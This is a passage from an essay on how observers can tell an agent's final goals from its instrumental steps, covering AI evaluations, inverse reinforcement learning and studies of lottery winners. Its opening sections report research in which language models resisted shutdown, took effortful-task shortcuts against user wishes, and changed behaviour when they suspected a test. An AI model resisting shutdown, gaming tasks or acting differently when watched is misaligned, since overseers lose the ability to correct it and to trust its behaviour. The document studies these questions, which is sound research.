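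They concluded that confusion had been the whole cause. But both rewrites did more than remove the misleading line. Both made the file longer, and one labeled the section on consequences as something models should ignore, while the other moved it into a list of past changes at the bottom. R1 may have overlooked the consequences, or followed the label and ignored them. Either way, the low scores would have disappeared even if R1 had been protecting itself. Deleting only the misleading line would be a better test. The same rewrites cut low scores by OpenAI's o3 from 31.6% to 0. But in a discussion of *Why did my model do that*, a companion piece, they regretted how strongly they had worded a conclusion about o3, because they couldn't read its full reasoning.

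Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, studied a setting where models sometimes resisted a shutdown that would interrupt their work. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 1,000 runs when its instructions gave the shutdown priority, and again in all 1,000 when the shutdown came after it had finished. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* also found that resistance depended on how clear the instructions were.

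The second of those changes removed the reason to resist but kept the original instructions, so the two results support each other. *Model Incrimination* (2026) makes this kind of agreement the standard of evidence. Its investigators read a model's written reasoning to form hypotheses, then test them by changing the environment in several independent ways. They concluded that one model, Kimi K2 Thinking, took shortcuts because it tended to prefer less effort. They were less sure whether it knew it was going against the user's wishes.

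### When the model suspects a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave as it thinks the tester wants, dropping a step it would take elsewhere or taking one it would otherwise avoid. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found signs of the latter. In 33% of the original runs where Gemini didn't comply at once, it considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. When its instructions had warned it about the shutdown, non-compliance was rarer, but Gemini considered this possibility in 89% of the non-compliant runs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda compare its situation to an escape room, where a player told that taking the key will end the game may assume that getting the key anyway is the puzzle.

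Changing a task can make a model suspicious, and that suspicion could explain why the model behaves differently in the two versions. For example, a model might leave a key alone in a world without doors because the key is so out of place that it looks like bait. Suspicion alone would not explain the difference if the model were equally suspicious in both versions.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues searched their models' messages and readable reasoning for signs that they suspected a test, and found 11 clear cases among the 1,680 runs. Most came from Gemini 3.1 Pro when the approved procedure was blocked, so suspicion was uneven across versions. In 10 of the 11 cases, the model did not take the shortcut, so suspicion would tend to make the effect of blocking the procedure look smaller than it was. The search can't detect suspicion that a model doesn't write down.

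### How much can behavior settle?

Some critics doubt that any number of such tests can reveal a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask what it means for a mouse to want cheese. It may want this piece or any piece, now or later, or it may only want to stop being hungry. One can always add a condition to the description of the goal, and the mouse's behavior so far will fit both versions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measures of goal-directedness show how well a model fits a system, not an objective property of the system.

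Experiments can answer part of this objection. An agent that wants this piece of cheese will behave differently from one that wants any piece when the experimenter swaps the cheese, just as the permeable wall separated the goal of going right from the goal of reaching the wall. If two descriptions would lead to the same choices in every possible environment, they count as the same goal by the standard of identifiability. The practical problem that Batson faced remains, because an experimenter has to think of each possibility before testing it. The formal guarantees offer little help because, as Arghal and colleagues note, language models are unlikely to meet Amin and Singh's assumptions.

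Language models also take on goals from their instructions, and such a goal may last only as long as the conversation. Changing the environment under one set of instructions can't show whether the model would pursue the same goal under another. In the comments on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, readers disagreed about how much this matters. One thought that if goals come from instructions, instructions can also limit the steps a model takes. Another replied that avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal, so a model could work that out anew in every conversation.

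Beliefs add further uncertainty, even when the goal is known. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and whose goal is for as many patients as possible to recover. Of every 100 patients, 40 have a certain blood pressure. The first treatment works for all 40, and the second for 20. Suppose another drug brings the other 60 patients to the same blood pressure, and nobody has seen how they respond to either treatment in that condition. The AI might believe that only the second treatment works for these 60, and so expect 40 recoveries from the first treatment and 80 from the second. Or it might believe that only the first works for them, and expect 100 and 20. Both beliefs fit everything the AI has seen and done, so an observer can't tell which treatment it will choose.

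The AI may rate the first treatment anywhere from 40 percentage points worse to 80 points better than the second. Watching it in more environments can narrow that range. If it secretly pursues a substitute for recovery that is present in at least 90% of recoveries, the range widens to between 64 points worse and 82 points better. If the observer knows that something about the environment will change but not how, the AI's behavior so far doesn't rule out any choice.

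### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can look inside a program, which Batson could not do with his participants. Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity, to reconstruct the grid as GPT-OSS-20B represented it. The best probe identified roughly 70% of the squares. Even on the largest grids, it placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but it was poor at finding walls.

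These maps can help to separate errors from goals. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, so the model may have been pursuing the goal but misreading the grid. Some wrong moves would be right on an inaccurate map by chance, and a comparison with scrambled maps would show how many. The researchers built these maps for grids without keys. A map of the grid with a useless key could show whether the model represented a door that wasn't there. If it did, fetching the key would have been an instrumental step based on a false belief.

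Reading information from a model doesn't prove that the model uses it. To check, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model was in a different place. Replacing one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, but replacing all the layers at once always did. The information that guides the model therefore seems to be spread over many layers.

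Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that probes can find goals at all, because different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks and found that a probe given a network's raw weights could not identify which task the network had learned. This is a problem for building one goal detector that works on every system. It matters less for Arghal and colleagues, who read the activity of a single model and could check the result against a known grid.

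Internal evidence can also point to the wrong goal. The CoinRun agent had a separate component that estimated how much reward would follow from each situation. Its estimate was highest just in front of the end wall, and the coin had no clear effect on it. From these estimates alone, one would expect the agent to stop at the wall, but it kept running when the wall was permeable.

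## Does ordinary human life supply enough variation?

An experimenter can make a wall in a video game permeable, but can't change most of a person's circumstances. Those circumstances do change without an experimenter, as when people move house, inherit money, lose jobs or retire. Rolland and colleagues suggest that an observer could learn as much from one person adapting to a changing environment as from several people in different environments, provided the person keeps wanting the same things. If enough of the right changes happen anyway, an observer could separate people's final goals from their instrumental steps just by keeping good records.

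### What choices reveal when nothing changes

An assistant could watch Alice choose vegetables over ice cream for years without learning whether she likes the taste or is looking after her health. Marklund and colleagues prove that a common way of learning from choices gets this wrong even with unlimited data.

The method asks a person to compare two short sequences of events, and assumes that the person prefers the sequence with more total reward. Marklund and colleagues assume instead that people also care where a sequence leaves them. The probability of choosing sequence h over sequence h′ is then

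$$\sigma\bigl([\text{reward along } h + V(\text{end of } h)] - [\text{reward along } h' + V(\text{end of } h')]\bigr)$$

V is the value of a state, and σ is a function that turns a difference into a probability, with 0 becoming one half. Suppose each sequence is a single move from the same state. The reward of the starting state cancels out, so the choice depends only on the values of the two states where the moves end. The learning program does not model value, so it attributes the whole difference to the rewards of those states. If the comparisons link all the states, the reward it learns equals the true value plus a constant. Under that learned reward, Alice enjoys vegetables themselves as much as everything she expects them to bring her. With longer sequences, the program learns a mixture of reward and value.

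Marklund and colleagues use a world of three states to show that an assistant that values the steps as well as the end can be disastrous, even though it might seem likely to help people along their way. A common state has reward 0, an instrumental step has reward −1, and a final goal has a large reward M. When an agent tries to leave the common state, it reaches the instrumental step with only a small probability ε. There it can stay or move on to the final goal, from which it always returns to the common state.

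Let M be 20 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves on spends about 100 time steps in the common state for each visit to the other two. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 in 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best possible average. Value means the total future reward above that average, and the table sets it to 0 in the common state.

| State | Reward | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
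| Instrumental step | −1 | 18.6 |
| Final goal | 20 | 19.8 |

An agent that mistakes these values for rewards expects 18.6 per time step from staying at the instrumental step forever, and only (18.6 + 19.8)/102, or about 0.38, from going around repeatedly. So it stays, and its true average is −1, the worst possible in this world. A much smaller mistake has the same effect. If the agent has every reward right except that it gives the instrumental step a reward of 1, it expects 1 per time step from staying and 21/102, or about 0.21, from going around.

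This world is dangerous because the agent can repeat the instrumental step as often as it likes but can't return to the final goal often. The video game *Montezuma's Revenge* has both features, since a player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and finishing the level ends the game. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play it with a reward learned from people. Marklund and colleagues report that the agent climbed to the top rung of the ladder and stayed there.

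They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists may first ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for increasingly long periods. A program that learned to value the one-minute successes might keep asking for them indefinitely, since a cured patient would leave and provide no more.

A better model of the person might correct the error, though more comparisons of the same kind would not. An observer who knew that people choose by value, and knew where every move leads, could subtract the value of the next state from the value of the current one. In the example, the instrumental step is worth 18.6 and the state after it 19.8. The difference is −1.2, and adding back the average of 0.19 gives the true reward of −1. (The observer doesn't know the average, so every reward is uncertain by the same constant.) This works only if reward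 depends on the state alone and not on the effort of acting. Otherwise, the observer still needs the environment to vary.

### Changes that nobody can influence

Much of what varies in ordinary life is beyond people's control, such as the weather or, for a small shop, the state of the economy. Rolland and colleagues prove that if an agent's surroundings include such an exogenous variable, observers can't identify the agent's reward however many agents they watch, even when the variable behaves differently around each agent.

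A farmer who enjoys sunshine shows why. Suppose every sunny day gives her an extra reward of 5, whatever she does that day. The expected total of these extras is

$$5 \times \bigl[P(\text{sun today}) + \gamma\,P(\text{sun tomorrow}) + \gamma^2\,P(\text{sun the day after}) + \dots\bigr]$$

A farmer can't change the chance of sun or rain, so any reward she gets from the weather itself adds the same amount to every option she has. A neighbor who doesn't care about sunshine but otherwise wants the same things will plow, sow and harvest on the same days. In general, an observer can add one constant to all the rewards on sunny days and another to all the rewards on rainy days without changing the predicted behavior. Watching farmers in other climates doesn't help, because they can't control the weather either.

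This gap matters little for telling means from ends. The constant raises the rewards of sowing and resting on a sunny day equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them. The farmer's choice between the two therefore doesn't show how she feels about the sun, but sunshine isn't a step she can take. The gap becomes important if she gets the chance to move somewhere sunnier, because she and her neighbor may then act differently, and her decision would provide evidence of how she feels about the sun.

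A second experiment by Rolland and colleagues has a more troublesome gap. They used a standard economic model of a firm that decides each period how much to invest in capital, such as machines and buildings. The firm has 20 possible levels of capital and 20 of productivity, which makes 400 states. Productivity fluctuates regardless of what the firm does. They compared two environments, with fluctuations of size 0.02 and 0.04. Identifying the reward requires the matrix in their rank condition to have a rank of 799, but its rank was only 552.

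Productivity, the exogenous variable, accounts for only 19 of this shortfall of 247. Its 20 levels allow 20 separate constants, and the condition already permits one overall constant. The rest presumably arises because the two environments are too alike. Productivity is more volatile in one of them, but investment turns into capital in the same way in both. A firm that wants capital only for what it produces will therefore act just like a firm that also enjoys owning capital and dislikes the act of investing by a matching amount. This is the same ambiguity as with the conflicted agent at the swing door, and it leaves open whether capital is a means or an end. An observer could resolve it if suppliers sometimes failed to deliver, so that the firm invested without getting the capital.

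Rolland and colleagues instead removed the ambiguity by assuming that the firm's reward is a weighted sum of three known features: its output, its remaining capital after wear and tear, and its investment. The matrix for this narrower problem reached the required rank of 803, and their program recovered the true weights of 1, 1 and −1, with no constant left over. The result depends on the list of features being complete. If the owner also enjoyed having a larger firm than a rival, the program would attribute that pleasure to one of the three features.

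Predicting behavior was easier than identifying the goals behind it. Without the list of features, the program could still predict what the firm would do when productivity fluctuated by 0.6, far more than in either environment it had seen. It had done the same on the windy grid after seeing four wind patterns. Rolland and colleagues suspect that the number of patterns needed depends on how many directions the wind can take. Likewise, a long record of someone's life through good and bad years may be enough to predict how they will act in the next bad year, but not what they would do if some familiar step stopped being useful.

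### Changing the future but not the present

Economists who study choices over time have to separate what people enjoy now from what they expect later, usually with data from one setting. Rust showed in 1994 that such data generally don't identify people's preferences. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out the extent of the problem. In their model, a person chooses among several alternatives in each period, and unpredictable influences that the observer can't see also affect the choice. The observer can assume any discount factor, any distribution for those influences, and any present and future utilities (rewards) for one alternative, and exactly one set of present utilities for the other alternatives will fit the data perfectly.

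Magnac and Thesmar cite Manski's 1993 observation that a model of someone who ignores the future can match whatever a forward-looking person does. Such a model has a discount factor of 0, which turns every instrumental step into a final goal, so a student who studies all night to become a doctor looks the same as one who just loves studying all night.

A natural remedy is to look for something that changes where a choice leads without changing how pleasant the choice is now. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) studies this remedy. The assumption that present utility is the same in two situations is called an exclusion restriction. It works like unlocking the door in the hall, which makes the key less useful but leaves it just as shiny and as far away.

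One example comes from drug insurance in the United States. Patients in one dataset paid 25% of their drug costs while total spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and then paid the full cost until it reached $5,726. Two patients in the 25% range pay the same share for a prescription today. But if one of them is close to the $2,510 limit late in the year, buying now may push her over it and make her next prescription more expensive. If she cuts back before reaching the limit, she is thinking ahead, because a patient who ignores the future wouldn't cut back until she had crossed it.

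Another of their examples, a simplified model of women's employment, shows how the method separates a means from an end. Each woman in the model has one of three levels of experience: novice, learner or seasoned worker. Working moves her up one level with probability 0.75, and not working moves her down one level with probability 0.5. Working has a utility of −0.5 for novices and learners and 0.5 for seasoned workers, who earn more. Not working has a utility of 0, and the true discount factor is 0.8.

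| Experience | Share who work | Utility of working, if women ignore the future | Utility of working, with a discount factor of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 44% | −0.24 | −0.5 |
| Learner | 56% | 0.24 | −0.5 |
| Seasoned | 71% | 0.90 | 0.5 |

Learners dislike working as much as novices do, but they are one step from the better-paid level and have some experience to lose. An observer who assumed that women ignore the future would wrongly conclude that learners like working.

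To find this out, the observer needs to know beforehand that novices and learners get the same present utility from working. Any difference in how often they work must then come from the future. Abbring and Daljord turn this into an equation with only one unknown:

$$\ln\frac{p_L}{1-p_L} - \ln\frac{p_N}{1-p_N} = \gamma\,\Delta\,(I - \gamma Q)^{-1} m$$

Here p_L and p_N are the shares of learners and novices who work. Q holds the probabilities of moving between levels when not working, and Δ describes how much more a learner's prospects change from working than a novice's do. For each level, m is minus the logarithm of the share who don't work. The observer can measure all of these, so the only unknown is the discount factor γ. The left side is 0.49. The right side is 0 if γ is 0, about 0.2 if γ is 0.5, and 0.49 if γ is 0.8. Only 0.8 fits, and the observer can then calculate the utilities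 in the last column.

One exclusion restriction doesn't always determine a single discount factor. In another of Abbring and Daljord's examples, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 fit the same data. People who care little about a large change in their prospects can act just like people who care a lot about a small one. A second restriction may rule out the wrong discount factor, because the true one has to satisfy both restrictions. Describing people who give extra weight to the present over all later times takes two discount factors, and *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that at least two restrictions are then necessary.

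An exclusion restriction also makes it possible to refute the model, which could otherwise fit any choices with some set of utilities. If no discount factor solves the equation under the restriction, the observer learns that an assumption was wrong.

Deadlines can also help distinguish final goals from instrumental steps. In the last period of a contract or career, a person has no later period to prepare for, so her choice depends only on present utility. Someone who attends evening classes until the month before retirement and then stops was probably attending for her job. This inference requires that the classes were as enjoyable in the last month as before, which is again an exclusion restriction, this time between two dates.

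### What lottery winners do about work

Most people work at least partly to earn money. A lottery prize reduces the need for that money, and winners are determined by chance. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) used official records to follow about 200,000 Swedish lottery players aged 21 to 64. People who buy more tickets tend to win more and may differ in other ways, so the study compared players only within groups where the size of the prize was random. One group was the 1,509 people who had each won exactly one prize of a certain kind in the December 1990 draw.

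Winners' yearly earnings before tax fell by about 1.1% of the prize. For a prize of 1 million kronor, or about $140,000, that is 5.5% of average earnings. Such a prize also lowered the share of winners in work by about 2 percentage points and shortened the working week by 1.3 hours. The effect began almost immediately and lasted more than ten years. Winners were no more likely than others to change employer or occupation.

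These changes are small, but they aren't good evidence that Swedes work because they enjoy it. The researchers estimate that a prize of 1 million kronor raises the average winner's lifetime wealth by about 21%, so most of the financial reason for working remains. Winners will give up the hours that were only just worth working before, and we can infer little about how much they enjoy their jobs from the hours they still work.

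The hours they do give up are also hard to interpret. A prize makes free time more attractive, because a winner can afford to travel or take up sailing. A winner may therefore work less while enjoying work as much as before, just as an agent that likes a key may leave it on the table when fetching it means giving up more.

Larger prizes are a better test. Arvey, Harpaz and Liao (2004), in *Work Centrality and Post-Award Work Behavior of Lottery Winners*, surveyed winners in Ohio and Iowa. The 117 people in the final sample had won an average of $3.63 million, and 100 of them (85.5%) were still working or had gone back to work. Those 100 had won an average of $2.59 million, which implies that the 17 who quit had won an average of nearly $10 million.

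Arvey and colleagues also asked how central work was to each winner's life, using statements such as "Life is worth living only when people get absorbed in work." Winners who scored higher were less likely to quit, and the difference was greatest among those with the largest prizes. The disappearance argument predicts this pattern, because people who need the money have to work whether or not they have other reasons to, and those other reasons determine whether they keep working once they no longer need it.

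The survey has serious weaknesses. Only 16% of the winners who received a questionnaire returned it, and people who are proud of having kept their jobs may be more willing to answer. Winners also rated the importance of work after deciding whether to quit, so those who had quit may have understated it. Results can also vary widely between surveys. Arvey and colleagues cite Kaplan, who reported in 1978 that nearly 80% of people who had won a million dollars stopped working, and in 1985 that 11% of a broader group of winners did.

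Taken at face value, the survey suggests that many people have some reason to work besides money, but it doesn't show that they want work for its own sake. Arvey and colleagues mention a sense of identity, self-esteem, status and accomplishment, and a job may be a means to any of these. One respondent, a 64-year-old bus driver who had won $20 million, said the prize would not affect his work habits. He may love driving, like chatting with the passengers, or dread having nothing to do. To find out, one would have to see whether he still wanted to drive an empty bus, or whether he would quit if he had company and something to do elsewhere.

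### When people choose their own circumstances

Most wealth doesn't come from lotteries, and people's goals affect how much they have. Suppose 20% of people love their work and would continue however rich they became, while everyone else would stop. If wealth arrived at random, 20% of rich people would still be working. But if those who love their work are four times as likely to become rich, they make up half of the rich, so half of the rich will still be working. An observer who compared rich people with poor people would greatly overestimate how many people would work if they didn't need the money.

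Following one person before and after a change avoids comparing people with different goals, but people often choose when to make a change. Someone may retire at 58 because she has grown tired of her job. The best data come from random changes, such as lottery wins, together with a record of anything that affected the odds, like how many tickets each player held.

It also helps if the people exposed to chance resemble everyone else. Part of the Swedish sample came from savings accounts that paid prizes instead of interest, and about half the population had one in the late 1980s. After adjusting for age and sex, Cesarini and colleagues found that lottery players were similar to other Swedes in income and marital status, but less educated in most of the samples.

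### When several things change at once

Retirement ends a person's salary, commute, daily contact with colleagues and authority at work all at once. If a retired manager becomes unhappy and looks for another post, an observer can't tell which of these she misses. A lottery win changes fewer things at once, but it still brings more than money. Arvey and colleagues note that winners receive so many requests and solicitations that they may be reluctant to answer any kind of letter.

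When a person's prospects change in ordinary life, their present circumstances often change too. Abbring and Daljord discuss Rust's study of Harold Zurcher, who managed a fleet of buses and decided when to replace their engines. To learn how much Zurcher cared about the future, an observer would need two mileages at which a bus costs the same to run today but has different prospects. But a bus that is likely to need a new engine soon may already cost more to run, so Abbring and Daljord consider the assumption that two such mileages exist questionable in this case.

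An observer can separate the parts of such a bundle if different people have different parts of it. A volunteer has colleagues but no salary, while someone on paid leave has a salary but sees no colleagues. Three benefits of a job can be present or absent in eight combinations. If the benefits contribute independently, the observer needs only four of these, one with all three benefits and three that each lack a different one. But if the benefits affect one another, as when a person would put up with losing either the pay or the company but not both, the observer may need all eight. Even then, the observer still needs to know what led people into each combination, because volunteers, for example, have chosen to volunteer.

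### When the necessary condition never occurs

Some tests would require circumstances that hardly anyone experiences. To find out whether people seek status for its own sake, researchers would want to observe them where status brings no friends, income or influence, and no society is like that. Observing people for longer doesn't help if those circumstances never occur.

The people themselves may not know what would happen either. Magnac and Thesmar point out that people can't learn from experience the consequences of events that never occur. A clerk who has never been rude to his boss may be polite only because he believes, perhaps wrongly, that rudeness would get him fired. His politeness would then be an instrumental step based on an untested belief. An observer who knew that the boss doesn't mind rudeness, and assumed that the clerk knew it too, might conclude that the clerk values politeness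 for itself.

If the condition has occurred for someone else in a similar position, the observer can study that person, though the clerk may have learned from the same case. Otherwise, the observer can describe the condition and ask people what they would do. According to For Work / Against Work, an online collection of research on work, about 90% of Israeli workers in two representative samples said they would continue to work if they no longer needed the money, though those who saw work mainly as a source of income were more inclined to stop. The 90% figure is close to the 85.5% of American lottery winners who did continue, but the two groups lived in different countries, and similar percentages don't show that people predict their own behavior well. A better check would be to ask many thousands of ticket holders before a draw, and then compare the winners' answers with what they do.

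### When the goals change too

Observing a person in a second environment doubles the evidence about their rewards. But if their goals may have changed completely in between, it also doubles the number of unknown rewards, so the observer is no better able to infer them.

People's goals change with age. Suppose a woman took every chance to travel for work at 25 but turns such trips down at 50. She may have traveled only to advance her career, which no longer requires it, or she may have loved travel for its own sake and lost interest. A comparison group can separate these explanations if chance decides whose circumstances change. Lottery winners and otherwise similar players who win little age at the same rate, so aging can't explain a difference that appears between them after the draw.

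A comparison group doesn't help if the change of circumstances itself alters what people want. A musician who hates playing at weddings, but needs the fee, may come to enjoy it after winning a fortune because she can now choose the songs. An observer who sees her still playing will wrongly conclude that the fee was never her only reason. If she enjoys playing only when she can choose the songs, her wants may have been the same all along, because she could never do that before. But if she has gradually grown fond of weddings, she has acquired a new final goal.

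To tell these apart, an observer would want to know how she felt about weddings before the win, and whether she still enjoys playing them if she loses the fortune and has to take requests again. If she does, she has probably come to like the weddings themselves. Otherwise, her pleasure depended on being free to turn requests down.

Arvey and colleagues had no measurements from before the win, so they rely partly on earlier research that found the importance Israeli workers gave to work changed little between 1971 and 1983. But an average can stay the same while individuals move in opposite directions, and few of those workers became millionaires during that period. Arvey and colleagues also found no significant link between prize size and the importance winners gave to work, which is some evidence that the money had not changed their attitudes.

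The Swedish records give further reason to think that wants don't drift much after a win. Earnings fell almost at once and then stayed near that lower level, as Cesarini and colleagues would expect of people who plan ahead and whose wants don't change. If winners had slowly lost their taste for work, the effect should have grown over the decade. Some winners may have lost their taste for work while others gained one, and earnings records alone can't rule that out. Asking players about their work before the draw and every few years afterward would show whether such changes occur.
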